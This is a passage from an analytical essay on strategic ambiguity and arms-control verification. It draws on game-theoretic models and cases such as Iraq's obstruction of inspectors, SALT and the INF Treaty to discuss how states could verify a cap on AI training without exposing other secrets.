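Now suppose B always refuses inspection. An ordinary B then tries to arm only about 39 percent of the time, and B ends up armed 36 percent of the time instead of 80 percent. That chance is enough to deter A unless A would gain more than 1 from attacking. A attacks 40 percent of the time, so an unarmed B is safer than if it had proved it was unarmed.

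An armed B refuses inspection too, because showing its weapons might make A think B is crazy. The suspicion is reasonable, since a crazy B benefits more from owning weapons in peacetime and so would gain more if showing them prevented an attack. If A became sure that an armed B was crazy, even a dovish A would attack in this example.

The same numbers also allow an outcome in which every armed B admits inspectors and A takes a refusal as proof of weakness. Which outcome occurs depends on what A and B expect of each other, so ambiguity can last in this model but does not have to.

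### Whether doubt replaces weapons

Ambiguity replaces some arming only if weapons are expensive enough. The cost of trying to arm, divided by the chance of success times the protection that weapons give in a war, must exceed the chance that A would attack if it knew that B always tried to arm but not whether it had succeeded. Here the ratio is 2.88 / (0.8 × 9) = 0.4 and the chance of attack is 0.18, so an ordinary B sometimes goes without weapons.

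| Cost of trying to arm | What ambiguity does to arming | Who benefits on A's side |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.30 | Nothing, because B tries to arm anyway | Nobody, and opportunists lose useful information |
| 1.30 to 2.45 | B tries less often | Hawks and doves, but not all opportunists |
| 2.45 to 3.20 | B tries less often | Every type of A |
| Above 3.20 | Nothing useful, because an ordinary B would not arm even under inspection | Nobody |

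A might do better still by promising not to attack an unarmed B, but an opportunistic A would break that promise once inspectors confirmed B was unarmed. Baliga and Sjöström point out that forgoing inspections in effect commits A not to exploit B's weakness.

Fewer weapons do not necessarily mean less war. In the example, A gains from the ambiguity because it faces an armed B much less often without inspections, while an ordinary B does about equally well either way. But A attacks 40 percent of the time without inspections, compared with 18 percent with them, and 36 percent of the attacks without inspections hit an armed B.

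For some costs of arming, Baliga and Sjöström find a third outcome, in which some opportunists demand inspections while hawks and doves both make conciliatory statements. B then has good reason to fear a demand for inspections, because A makes one only if it would attack should B prove unarmed.

### Why states keep each other guessing

*Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War* (Meirowitz and Sartori, 2008) considers two states that start with no secrets and invest in their militaries before they bargain. Across a large class of models, the states have reasons to keep each other guessing about how much they have built, even though this creates a risk of war. The paper uses this result to explain why governments spend so much on secrecy and often disagree about the balance of power.

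The earlier example of a weak or strong B shows how this can happen. Suppose B can arm, and so become strong, for 0.15. If A were certain that B had armed, A would demand only 0.4, so B could secretly stay weak, save the 0.15 and still keep 0.6. If A were certain that B was weak, it would demand 0.7. B would then do better to arm secretly and fight, which is worth 0.6 − 0.15 = 0.45, than to accept 0.3. B therefore has to be unpredictable. In equilibrium, B arms 60 percent of the time, A demands 0.7 half the time, and conflict occurs 30 percent of the time.

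If an inspection let A see what B had built, there would be no conflict, but B would arm every time. B gets 0.45 on average and A gets 0.4 with or without the inspection, so neither has any reason to pay for one.

### Iraq from 1991 to 2003

After losing the Gulf War in 1991, Iraq promised to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programs but tried to hide parts of them from United Nations inspectors. That summer Saddam Hussein ordered his officials to destroy the weapons. According to War on the Rocks' *The Icarus Trap*, they kept no records that could have proved the destruction to the inspectors.

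In 1995 Saddam's son-in-law, who had run Iraq's military industry, defected, and Iraq admitted that it had developed biological weapons. It destroyed its remaining biological facilities in 1996 under UN supervision, according to the Iraq Survey Group's *Regime Strategic Intent* (2004). But it kept obstructing inspectors, who left at the end of 1998 and returned only in late 2002. The United States invaded in March 2003 and found no such programs.

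Saddam may have obstructed inspections to keep Iran in doubt. In 2004 he told the FBI that the threat from Iran was his main reason for not readmitting inspectors, according to UPI's *Saddam says Iran threat to Iraq, docs say* (2009). An Iraqi general described the policy to American researchers as "deterrence by doubt". Saddam also believed that chemical weapons had stopped Iranian offensives in the 1980s.

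This would have given Iraq two enemies with opposite reasons to attack. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* models such a case, in which one adversary is inclined to attack a weak country and the other to attack a country that is becoming strong. Proof that Iraq had disarmed might have made the United States less likely to attack but Iran more likely to.

The Iraqi records offer little support for this explanation. Helfont (2023), in *The Iraq War's Intelligence Failures Are Still Misunderstood*, reports that scholars have found no evidence of such a strategy in millions of pages. The general later retracted his account and said Western media reports had influenced him. Saddam told Ba'ath Party members in June 1995 that Iraq had no such weapons, according to a meeting record summarized in Wilson Center's *Saddam Hussein Meeting with Ba’ath Party Members*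 (1995). In another closed meeting a few years later, he said "not even one screw" was left.

Iraq's public denials are weaker evidence, because a country can create doubt by refusing inspectors without ever claiming to be armed. Saddam also shared his strategic thinking with very few people. But *Regime Strategic Intent* found that between 1998 and 2003 Iraqi leaders saw Iran as a long-term danger, not an imminent one. That makes it harder to see why they would have risked so much to keep Iran unsure whether Iraq was armed.

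The other explanation is that Saddam feared inspections would help the United States overthrow him. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) describes a covert American campaign to support his domestic opponents. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. The security agency that had hidden Iraq's weapons also guarded Saddam, so inspectors could not confirm that the hiding had stopped without learning how it protected him. His palaces posed the same problem because they were large enough to conceal weapons work.

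Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed involved the palaces or this agency. A leader who mainly wanted to keep Iran guessing would have had as much reason to obstruct visits to factories and laboratories. In recorded meetings, Saddam's officials also discussed whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. This evidence dates from the time of the decisions, so it deserves more weight than what Saddam said later as a prisoner.

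Iraq also had little to gain from taking the risk. Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, argues that Iraqi leaders expected sanctions to continue whether they admitted more or kept denying. Saddam told his advisers that they could have sanctions with inspectors or without them. *Sanctions with Inspectors* rates the threats against Iraq as highly credible throughout the 1990s, but Iraq made concessions only in years when it also had some reason to believe that cooperation would bring relief. In 2002 it had little such reason, and it readmitted inspectors only because the threat had grown.

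Fear for the regime best explains which inspections Iraq blocked. Iraq also saw little point in allowing them because it got no reward for doing so. Iran probably had more to do with Saddam's wish to rebuild the weapons once sanctions ended. Orders also did not always reach the officials who dealt with inspectors. The Belfer Center's *Cheater's Dilemma* notes that these officials behaved as if they had something to hide even after August 1995, when Saddam ordered full cooperation.

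American officials took the obstruction as evidence of weapons. In February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell cited intercepted orders to clean a site before inspectors arrived. Iraqi records later showed that Iraq's officials were worried about residue from a program that had ended long before. The invasion resembles the mistaken preventive wars in Debs and Monteiro's model.

### Israel's silence

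Israel is in nearly the opposite position. Outsiders generally believe it has nuclear weapons, but it does not confirm this. A seminar report, *Baliga and Sjostrom on strategic ambiguity and arms proliferation* (2008), calls Israel the most puzzling case, because a country that wants to deter attacks would seem to have every reason to reveal its weapons.

Israel can deter its enemies without announcing that it has nuclear weapons if they already believe it does. Baliga and Sjöström cite the view that an announcement could invite sanctions or encourage an arms race. A North Korean official gave a similar reason for ambiguity when he told visiting American scientists that the United States might act against his country if they reported that it had nuclear weapons.

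Other governments can ignore a widely held belief more easily than an official admission. A published verdict that Israel had nuclear weapons might therefore harm the country even if its rivals learned nothing new.

### Which capabilities are worth revealing

In 1887, during difficult negotiations with Russia, the German chancellor Otto von Bismarck showed the Russian ambassador his secret treaty with Austria. Lindsey (2015) uses this and other cases in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War* to show that leaders have often found ways to prove their strength while giving up little. Germany still had its ally after the ambassador read the treaty, whereas Japan's plan for attacking Russia in 1904 would have lost much of its value if the Russians had read it.

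In *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long study military capabilities that depend on secrecy. A state may gain political influence by revealing such a capability, but its rival may then find a way to counter the capability. They argue that states are more likely to reveal a capability if they could duplicate it or if the rival may be unable to counter it.

The bargaining example shows how much a state can lose this way before proof stops benefiting it. A strong B expects 0.6 from conflict, in which A wins with probability 0.3. Suppose conflict is certain unless B proves its strength, and B makes the offer after doing so. If A learned nothing useful from the proof, B could keep 0.8. If A learned enough to raise its chance of winning to 0.5, B could keep only 0.6, the same as it expects from conflict. B gains only if the proof raises A's chance of winning by less than 0.2, the total cost of conflict.

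States can also reveal information to mislead. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* describes disclosures that provoke a rival into spending money on defenses against a capability it only partly understands. A rival that expects this will discount whatever a state chooses to show, unless an intermediary can confirm that the capability is real.

### What AI developers have reason to hide

An unknown flaw in a rival's software is the clearest case of an advantage that disappears when revealed, because the rival can fix it. A large computing center or a generally capable model keeps most of its value after rivals learn that it exists. A model that quickly finds new flaws falls between the two, since its owner can reveal a few flaws to prove what the model can do and then find others. By Green and Long's reasoning, a developer should be more willing to demonstrate such a model than to hand over the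 list of flaws it has found.

Suppose a developer's unreleased model found a weakness in a widely used encryption code. The developer could publish the finding, or restrict access and warn only its own government.

Restricting access to the finding would give users time to switch to a safer code before attackers could exploit the weakness. But if other governments suspected that such a finding existed, they would not know whether the developer's government could read their messages, and some might assume that it could. If rivals would soon find the same weakness, keeping it secret would bring only a brief advantage.

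Unreleased models let a leader and a laggard both stay ambiguous. A leader that proved it had a very strong model could provoke the sabotage that Delaney considers likely if China feared losing nearly all its power. A laggard that proved it had no secret model would show the leader that demanding harsher terms was safe. If both decline to discuss their unreleased models, neither can tell from the other's silence whether it is facing a leader or a laggard.

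A state is less likely to substitute ambiguity for an AI program than for a weapons program. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, B sometimes goes without weapons because they are expensive and useful mainly in war. Companies can sell AI in peacetime, and governments expect it to bring economic growth, so a laggard has reason to keep training models even if doubt about its capabilities already protects it. It also has to show its models to customers to sell them. The argument that inspections would provoke more arming is therefore more convincing for projects with no commercial use, such as tools for attacking a rival's networks.

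### Which reasons a coarse verdict would remove

A coarse verdict helps a party that wants to protect secrets the verdict does not disclose, but not a party that wants to hide the verdict itself.

| Reason for staying ambiguous | Would a coarse verdict remove it? |
|---|---|
| Inspectors would see unrelated secrets, such as a leader's security arrangements | Yes, if the party trusts the intermediary not to pass them on |
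| A capability would lose its value if rivals knew the details | Yes, if the verdict leaves the details out |
| Proof of weakness would invite an attack or harsher terms | No, if the verdict reveals the weakness |
| Proof of strength would invite sabotage | No, if the verdict reveals the strength |
| An official admission would force others to respond | Only if the verdict stays confidential |
| Admitting past cheating would bring more punishment | No, unless the other side agrees not to punish it |

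The two explanations of Iraq's behavior therefore lead to opposite predictions. If Saddam was protecting his regime, he could have accepted a one-word verdict from an intermediary he was sure the CIA had not penetrated. If he was bluffing Iran, he did not want anyone to confirm that he had no weapons, however discreet the inspectors were. A confidential verdict for Washington alone might have worked, but only if it never leaked.

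Under the reference agreement, a verdict of "compliant" would not reveal software flaws, cryptographic results or how well the declared models performed, so a country could sign and still keep those secret. But the verdict would end any doubt about whether the country had a large hidden project. A laggard could no longer rely on that doubt for protection, and a leader would still have to worry that its declared runs gave a saboteur some idea of the size of its program.

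The two sides could fix terms before the inspection, so that a laggard would not face harsher demands if the inspection exposed its weakness. The laggard would still need a reason to believe that the leader would honor those terms afterward. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, B refuses inspectors because an opportunistic A cannot make such a promise believable.

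## What inspection reveals besides compliance

If Iraq blocked inspectors to protect Saddam's regime, it faced what Coe and Vaynman call the transparency–security trade-off, in which monitoring that reveals compliance also reveals secrets the other side could exploit. They consider this the main reason states so rarely agree to limit their weapons. The trade-off could arise with AI too, because inspectors searching a data center for undeclared training runs may learn what else its owner does with the chips.

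A 1951 CIA estimate warned that more frequent and thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviet Union to hide weapons, but would also reveal more American secrets.

### A state that can open itself to monitoring

In every period of Coe and Vaynman's model, A and B divide a prize worth 1. A either starts a costly conflict or offers B a share. B chooses whether to open itself to monitoring, accepts or refuses the offer, and then secretly decides whether to pay for an attempt to arm. If the attempt succeeds, everyone learns of it at once. If it fails, A may or may not detect it, and B can try again in the next period. "Conflict" covers anything costly A might do to preserve its power, including war, sanctions, covert action or an arms buildup of its own.

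Without a deal, B tries to arm. It also stays closed to inspection, because a better-informed A would do better in a conflict. B is not trying to hide the arming, which A expects anyway.

Under a deal, B promises not to arm and A gives it a larger share in return. If A catches B cheating, the deal ends.

### Deals that rest on intelligence alone

Coe and Vaynman call a deal "closed" if A has to monitor it with its own spies, satellites and intercepted messages. A closed deal is possible if and only if

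δ[λ + τ_c(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ[W_B(armed) − P_B] − k

The symbols mean:

- δ is the weight on the next period, as in Powell's condition.
- λ is the chance that one period's attempt to arm succeeds.
- τ_c is the chance that A detects a failed attempt while B is closed.
- S is the surplus, meaning what the two sides together would lose if the deal collapsed.
- W_B(armed) is what B could get from conflict once it had armed.
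- P_B is what B gets if A catches it and ends the deal.
- k is what one attempt costs B.

The right side is B's temptation to cheat. The left side is the largest reward A could offer for compliance, multiplied by the chance that B would lose it by cheating.

Suppose δ is 0.95, which makes the prize worth 20 over all periods. A conflict now would leave A with 10 and B with 8, so the surplus from avoiding it is 2. Once armed, B could get 16, a gain of 8, and each attempt to arm reduces B's payoff by 0.2. If an attempt succeeds one time in ten, B's temptation is 0.95 × 0.1 × 8 − 0.2 = 0.56, and A must detect at least 22 percent of failed attempts to outweigh it. If an attempt succeeds one time in five, the temptation is 1.32 and A must detect 62 percent.

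A state needs closer monitoring if it could arm quickly or gain a lot by arming. Coe and Vaynman point out that it takes less monitoring to hold a country with nuclear expertise to a hundred warheads than to none, because a few hidden warheads would matter less if the country already had a hundred. By the same logic, a cap on AI training needs closer monitoring the more a single undeclared run could achieve.

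The reference agreement binds both sides, so the surplus has to deter both from cheating. Coe and Vaynman extend the model to this case. If A had the same costs and gains from arming as B, each would have to detect 54 percent of the other's failed attempts instead of 22 percent. If attempts succeeded one time in five, even certain detection would not be enough to deter both.

### When B has to let inspectors in

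If A's own intelligence is too weak, B can offer an "open" deal, in which it admits inspectors, permits overflights or reports on its activities. This raises A's chance of detection from τ_c to τ_o. The earlier inequality must still hold with τ_o in place of τ_c, and with S and P_B adjusted for the fact that A could now attack a B that it understands better. A second condition applies as well:

1 + δW_A(open) + δ[λW_B(armed) + (1 − λ)C_B] − k ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

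W_A(open) is what A could get from conflict while B is open. C_B is what B gets if it expels the inspectors, tries to arm and fails. The right side is the value of the prize over all periods. The 1 on the left is the first period's prize, which the two sides divide before either can break the deal. The condition means that there must be enough to give A what it could get by exploiting the inspections and B what it could get by ending them and trying to arm.

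In the example, A expects 10 from conflict with a closed B. The second condition holds if inspections raise this to at most 11.4 when arming succeeds one time in ten, or at most 10.6 when it succeeds one time in five.

Now suppose A can detect 10 percent of attempts on its own. Each additional 10 percentage points of detection also reveals secrets that would give A 0.2 more in a conflict and B 0.2 less.

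| Chance that an attempt to arm succeeds | Detection A needs if inspections reveal no other secrets | Detection A needs if they do | Most detection B can safely allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 22 percent | 23 percent | 81 percent |
| 20 percent | 62 percent | 79 percent | 41 percent |

Many levels of inspection would satisfy both sides when arming is slow. When arming is faster, A needs more detection but B can safely allow less, so they reach no deal even though both would gain from one.

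Coe and Vaynman trace this failure to a commitment problem. A cannot commit to not using what its inspectors learn, so B keeps them out and A cannot tell whether B is arming. The private information problem is therefore partly a result of the commitment problem, and sending more inspectors of the same kind would not solve it.

### If monitoring revealed nothing else

Suppose instead that monitoring told A whether B was arming and gave it no other military advantage. Coe and Vaynman prove that the two sides would then always make a deal, and that the monitoring would never have to be perfect. B would do better with a deal than without one, so it would have no reason to refuse any access A needed.

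This is the strongest formal case for verification that preserves secrecy. It implies that an intermediary revealing only whether B complied could make agreements possible that ordinary inspectors could not, even if B's temptation to cheat were very large.

The result depends on several assumptions. The most important for AI is that periods are short enough for A to notice and respond before an attempt to arm is likely to succeed. In the example, once an attempt has more than about a 28 percent chance of success per period, B would cheat even if A were certain to catch every failed attempt. If a hidden training run could produce a decisive model before the other side could react, keeping the inspections discreet would not save the deal.

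The model also limits uncertainty to whether B is arming. Both sides know each other's strength and resolve, so the model leaves out a laggard that fears any proof of its weakness. It also leaves out false alarms, although Coe and Vaynman say that a modest number would not change the results much. Finally, it assumes that a successfully armed B will reveal its new power to demand better terms, but an AI developer might prefer to keep a powerful AI system secret and use it for further research.

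### Ships, armies and aircraft between the world wars

Britain, the United States, Japan and other naval powers limited their largest warships in the Washington treaty of 1922 and the London treaty of 1930. Neither treaty provided for inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty expected to hear about any new one before long. Spies could miss small violations of the tonnage limits, but governments thought these mattered little. The limits held back naval competition until the mid-1930s.

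The same governments discussed limits on armies and aircraft but agreed on none. Conscription let a country expand its army quickly, and factories that built civilian aircraft could switch to bombers. Inspectors could have monitored such limits. The Allies had supervised German disarmament closely after the First World War, and even the French thought the supervision had worked.

Britain refused to accept similar inspections. The Admiralty warned that some of its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, which was tolerable only while other countries did not know. If France found out, it might stop believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. The United States worried that Japan would learn too much about American defenses in the Philippines.

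In the model, the danger is that the inspecting side will exploit what it learns in a conflict, but Britain was at least as worried about losing the confidence of a friendly country. A narrower report could have helped with either problem. An inspector who said only that British forces were within the limits would not have revealed how far below the limits they were.

### Satellites and missiles

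In 1964 the United States proposed freezing both superpowers' missiles, bombers and missile defenses, with extensive inspections. The Soviet Union refused. American officials privately concluded that they could not check Soviet compliance without inspections, but they did not want Soviet inspectors in their own factories either. In 1972 the two countries signed SALT I, which relied on satellites for verification. Satellites could count missile silos and submarines more reliably than the missiles themselves, so the agreement limited silos and submarines.

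Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites, but *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) gives a different explanation. American satellites had already found the main Soviet launch sites by 1962, but the Soviet military and space programs used the same rockets and launch facilities. By the early 1970s the Soviet Union was putting its military missiles in underground silos and launching spacecraft from large surface sites, so analysts could easily tell them apart. The 1964 freeze would also have left the Soviet Union with fewer weapons than the United States, which gave it another reason to reject the deal. The comparison therefore shows that a deal became easier to monitor, but not how much of the change came from better satellites.

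The 1987 INF Treaty, which eliminated American and Soviet land-based intermediate-range missiles, required inspections because mobile launchers could move at night and evade satellites. The United States had first demanded inspections anytime, anywhere. Critics called this the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have let Soviet inspectors into even a Kellogg's cereal plant. American officials eventually decided that such inspections would expose too many American secrets, including stealth technology.

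One Soviet factory made both the banned SS-20 missile and the permitted SS-25. Their first stages were identical, but their second stages differed in size. American engineers developed an X-ray scanner that could measure the second stage as a missile left the factory, without anyone opening its canister. The United States knew that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, but accepted this in return for better protection of its own secrets. The Soviets still complained later that the scanner's images were several centimeters larger than the agreement allowed.

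Besides the introduction of the scanner, Moscow's attitude toward inspections changed. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, the head of the Soviet general staff objected that inspections of conventional forces in Europe would expose how weak and disorganized Soviet divisions were. Political leaders overruled him because they had concluded that inspections would embarrass the military more than they would endanger the country. Both changes happened within a few years, so it is hard to say whether the scanner would have been enough without the change in attitude.

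Coe and Vaynman also note that the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would not have considered safe for itself, expecting the Soviet Union to take the blame for refusing. An offer to open data centers to a rival would likewise be weak evidence of a government's sincerity if the government expected the rival to say no.

The arms races that Coe and Vaynman study, including the one with Iraq, account for about 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. So the trade-off arose in some of the largest arms races, but the figure doesn't measure how much of that spending the trade-off caused.

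### What makes a technology hard to inspect

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe ask why the trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. They classify 24 military technologies by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and by how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. Monitors need closer access when the uses look alike, and that access exposes more secrets when the technology is widely used.

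| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military and civilian uses look different | Easiest to limit, such as long-range missiles from the 1970s | States can rely on intelligence or restricted inspections, as with warships |
| Military and civilian uses look alike | States may accept intrusive inspections, as with nuclear material | "Dead zone", such as drones and cyber weapons |

International inspectors can examine a nuclear plant closely without learning much about a country's army or the rest of its industry. In what Vaynman and Volpe call the dead zone, inspectors would need similarly close access to technology used throughout a country's military and economy. Vaynman and Volpe place five technologies in this zone and find only one major agreement there, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems.

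Space technology entered the dead zone as it developed. By the 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. When the superpowers discussed banning anti-satellite weapons, the Soviet Union repeatedly asked for the ban to cover the American space shuttle. The United States insisted that the shuttle was not a weapon but struggled to find a way to prove it. Three rounds of talks failed between 1978 and 1989.

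In their 2025 chapter in Kreps and colleagues' collection, Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the dead zone too. A company can use a model to plan deliveries, and an army can use the same model to plan attacks. They argue that to verify limits on such models, inspectors would probably need to see the algorithms, the training data and the plans for using the models. They therefore reject proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites.

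Their study of 24 technologies does not test this claim directly. It leaves out technologies that only improve other weapons, and the 2025 chapter treats AI as mainly that kind of technology.

The argument is also weaker against a cap on training than against a ban on military AI. Under the reference agreement, an undeclared run above the limit is a violation whether the model is for a hospital or an army, so inspectors don't have to work out its purpose. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option for the 1930s, when governments could have banned all mechanized vehicles, both civilian and military. Violations would have been easier to spot, but the civilian economy would have lost its trucks and tractors. A strict cap on training also prevents valuable civilian models.

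### What inspectors would learn in a data center

Checking compliance with a cap on training can expose other secrets kept in the same building. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) considers an agreement almost identical to the reference agreement. A cluster of advanced chips may serve scientists, paying customers, intelligence analysts and the military. To check whether a declared training run stayed below the limit, a monitor might ask how many chips there are, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are computing. The answers could also reveal how fast a country could mobilize computing power in a crisis, where its bottlenecks are, and how a leading laboratory trains its models.

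States could verify some limits on AI through intelligence alone. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests using satellite and infrared images, together with suppliers' records of the specialized equipment that data centers need. But a site that was underwater or otherwise well hidden would be hard to find this way. An image of a known data center may show that it is running, but not whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions. A closed deal could therefore cover the construction of very large sites more easily than their use, much as SALT I covered silos better than missiles.

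A deal that opens AI data centers to inspectors would be safer if those sites held fewer unrelated secrets. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends building AI data centers apart from other data centers and from sensitive military sites. Similarly, the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran let inspectors closely monitor reactors and enrichment plants but did not provide for monitoring at the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Coe and Vaynman argue that access to the bases might have made the deal too dangerous for Iran to accept.

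But a country that moved its secret work to separate buildings would also gain a place to hide an illegal run. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests cutting military data centers off from outside networks and letting only a minimal statement of compliance leave the site. This would protect secrets at declared sites but would not reveal activity at undeclared ones.

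### A cartel instead of a treaty

Vaynman and Volpe's proposed AI cartel would try to move AI-enabled weapons out of the dead zone. Members could mark military AI with watermarks or distinct hardware, develop it on separate networks, or require that a human be able to audit its decisions. They would check one another's compliance and refuse to sell advanced military AI to countries that did not adopt the same standards.

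Companies might join for commercial reasons, since governments are large customers and could buy only from members. The American chemical industry supported the treaty banning chemical weapons partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost it $600 million a year. Governments can also enforce rules in ways that companies cannot, as customs agencies do for the international scheme that certifies diamonds.

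A state that wanted a secret advantage could leave the watermark off a system, and inspectors would again have to look through civilian systems to find it. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that cartel members would be tempted to cheat. They think the cartel could work only if no member could keep a secret lead for long or gain much from it, and if the rules did not expose companies' secrets. They expect major powers to reach new AI capabilities at nearly the same time, and breakthroughs to be fairly visible because companies lead the work. Powerful unreleased models make that visibility less certain.

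The cartel would also put no limits on training. It might reduce suspicion about weapons, but it would not slow a race to build more capable models.

### Better analysis also helps spies

AI could make monitoring cheaper and more accurate, but Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, argues that this may not make agreements easier, because the same technology can extract more military secrets from the same information. The effect depends on how well states can monitor without cooperation, whether they can show that they control the information they collect, and how much the technology helps cheaters hide.

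One of Daley's three warnings about AI verification is that compliance data can reveal more than compliance. A series of brief compliance reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of chip failures could show how reliable a country's computers are. An analyst could combine these with satellite images, power use, hiring and publications to estimate when the next model will arrive. The inspected country also has to consider what a rival, using future systems, might learn from data handed over today.

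Coe and Vaynman's model suggests that better analysis makes a deal harder only if it improves spying more than detection. If it doubled both the detection and the military secrets that A got from a given amount of data, B could hand over half as much and be no worse off. It is plausible that spying would improve more, because A needs to catch a violation soon but can search stored data for secrets for years. In the slower case in the table above, if each 10 points of detection gave A a gain of 0.8 in a conflict instead of 0.2, A would need 31 percent detection but B could safely allow only 28 percent, so a deal that had been easy would fail.

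Better analysis of information that A collects without B's help gives B little reason to refuse a deal, because A can use it to spy whether or not the two sides sign anything. If the analysis improved detection enough, B might not have to admit inspectors.

Daley's other two warnings are that evidence of compliance and military secrets are often found in the same place, as Coe and Vaynman show, and that governments decide politically how much verification is enough. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests and the United States wanted seven, but neither number came from seismologists. The dispute was partly about whether a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. This was possible in principle, but nobody knew how practical it would be, and opponents of a ban could treat any chance that it would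 work as a reason to reject the ban. The treaty that year left out underground tests, the ones that would have required inspections.

Daley thinks these problems could reinforce one another in AI. A country that fears spying restricts the data it provides, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Opponents of the agreement in the other country use this doubt to demand closer monitoring, which makes the first country more afraid of spying. To slow this cycle, Daley recommends that the two sides test monitoring methods together before their positions harden, measuring what each method detects and what else it reveals. Scientists took two decades to do this for nuclear tests.

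Daley also wants monitoring systems to separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, and to let the inspected country check what the systems collected, kept and passed on. He writes that it is still conjecture whether this can work against a determined state. Coe and Vaynman think an intermediary could in principle remove the trade-off. But both sides would have to trust it to report violations honestly and to keep rival spies out, which the United Nations inspectors in Iraq reportedly failed to do.

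## What an intermediary that reports only a verdict could change

A mediator who only listens to two rivals' claims can help them reach a deal by carrying messages, keeping confidences and suggesting terms, but has to allow for claims that may be false. A verifier can do more because it checks those claims against evidence that the parties cannot easily fake. Coe and Vaynman assume a verifier when they show that a deal is always possible if monitoring reveals nothing but compliance.

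### What a mediator can do with unproved claims

A mediator who cannot check claims has to give both sides a reason to be honest. An arrangement is incentive compatible if no party gains by lying about its private information. By the revelation principle, two sides who can reach an outcome through any bargaining procedure can also reach it by telling a mediator the truth under some incentive-compatible arrangement. Economists can therefore limit their search to such arrangements. If none of them guarantees peace, no sequence of offers, threats and summits can.

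*Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) uses this principle to study a buyer and a seller who each know only what a good is worth to themselves. The seller gains by overstating that value and the buyer by understating it. If they are unsure whether a sale would benefit both, no voluntary arrangement can produce every mutually beneficial sale without money from an outsider.

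War differs from trade in that some settlement is always better for both sides than fighting, and a state can walk away even after hearing the final terms. Fey and Ramsay, in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, allow for both differences and find that whether war can be ruled out depends partly on what the two sides are unsure about. If both know that A would win with probability 0.6 but neither knows the other's cost of fighting, they can split the prize 0.6 to 0.4. Both prefer this to war whatever their costs, and neither can gain by lying because the split doesn't depend on what they say. But if they are unsure about strength and the costs of war are low enough, every procedure that lets states refuse an agreement carries some risk of war.

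The example of a weak or strong B shows why. A wins with probability 0.6 against a weak B and 0.3 against a strong one, and conflict costs each side 0.1. Suppose A thinks there is an 80 percent chance that B is weak. To guarantee peace, a mediator must give both types of B the same share, or both will claim to be the type that gets more. A strong B expects 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 from conflict, so the share must be at least 0.6, which leaves A with at most 0.4. But A expects 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.44 from conflict, so it refuses.

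An outsider could close this gap by adding 0.04. Fey and Ramsay discuss such subsidies from third countries or international organizations. The gap would also disappear if conflict reduced each side's payoff by at least 0.12. Two governments that both considered an AI race very dangerous might therefore need only a mediator.

Without a subsidy, the mediator can still make conflict less likely. Suppose it asks B in private whether B is weak or strong. If B says "weak", the mediator proposes an even split. If B says "strong", the mediator proposes 0.4 for A two-thirds of the time and otherwise ends the talks, which leads to conflict. A weak B gets 0.5 by telling the truth. If it lied, it would get 0.6 two-thirds of the time and 0.3 otherwise, which also averages 0.5, so it has no reason to lie.

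The mediator does better when its proposals don't fully reveal what B said. If B says "weak", the mediator proposes 0.4 for A 40 percent of the time and an even split otherwise. If B says "strong", it proposes 0.4 for A 80 percent of the time and otherwise ends the talks. A weak B now expects 0.54 whether it lies or not. When A hears a proposal of 0.4, it puts the chance that B is weak at two in three and expects 0.4 from conflict, so it has no reason to refuse.

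| Arrangement | Chance of conflict if B is strong | Overall chance of conflict |
|---|---|---|
| A makes a single demand of 0.7 | 100 percent | 20 percent |
| Mediator whose proposal always reveals B's type | 33 percent | 6.7 percent |
| Mediator whose proposal sometimes hides B's type | 20 percent | 4 percent |
| Verifier who proves B's type | 0 | 0 |

Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015) find the same advantage in *Mediation and Peace*. When conflict is intense or uncertainty is large, their mediator improves on direct talks by not telling a side for certain that its rival is weak. They also find that an arbitrator who could enforce a settlement would prevent no more conflicts than this mediator. The same is true in the example, where the arbitrator could not get below 4 percent.

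These results require the mediator to let some conflicts happen even though it knows that both sides would rather avoid them. If it always prevented conflict, a weak B could claim to be strong at no risk. A may not want the mediator, because it expects 0.44 under the vague arrangement but 0.6 from making its own harsh demand. It would therefore accept mediation only if it could not dictate terms.

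A party that can prove exactly as much as it chooses may not need an intermediary. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) proves that, in a class of cases where full disclosure would leave the informed party with no gain, that party can get virtually the same payoffs by showing its own evidence as it could through an intermediary that knows everything. But in some equilibria it does worse than if it had no evidence to show. An intermediary is more useful when showing the evidence for a harmless fact would also reveal a secret.

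### A strong state with a hidden weak point

In DiGiovanni and Clifton's example, the strong country (B here) has a weak point at one of two sites, and its rival (A) does not know which. Suppose A would gain 0.1 by raiding the right site and lose 0.2 by raiding the wrong one. A will not guess, because it would lose 0.05 on average. If A knew which site was weak, it would raid that site even after a settlement, and B would lose 0.3.

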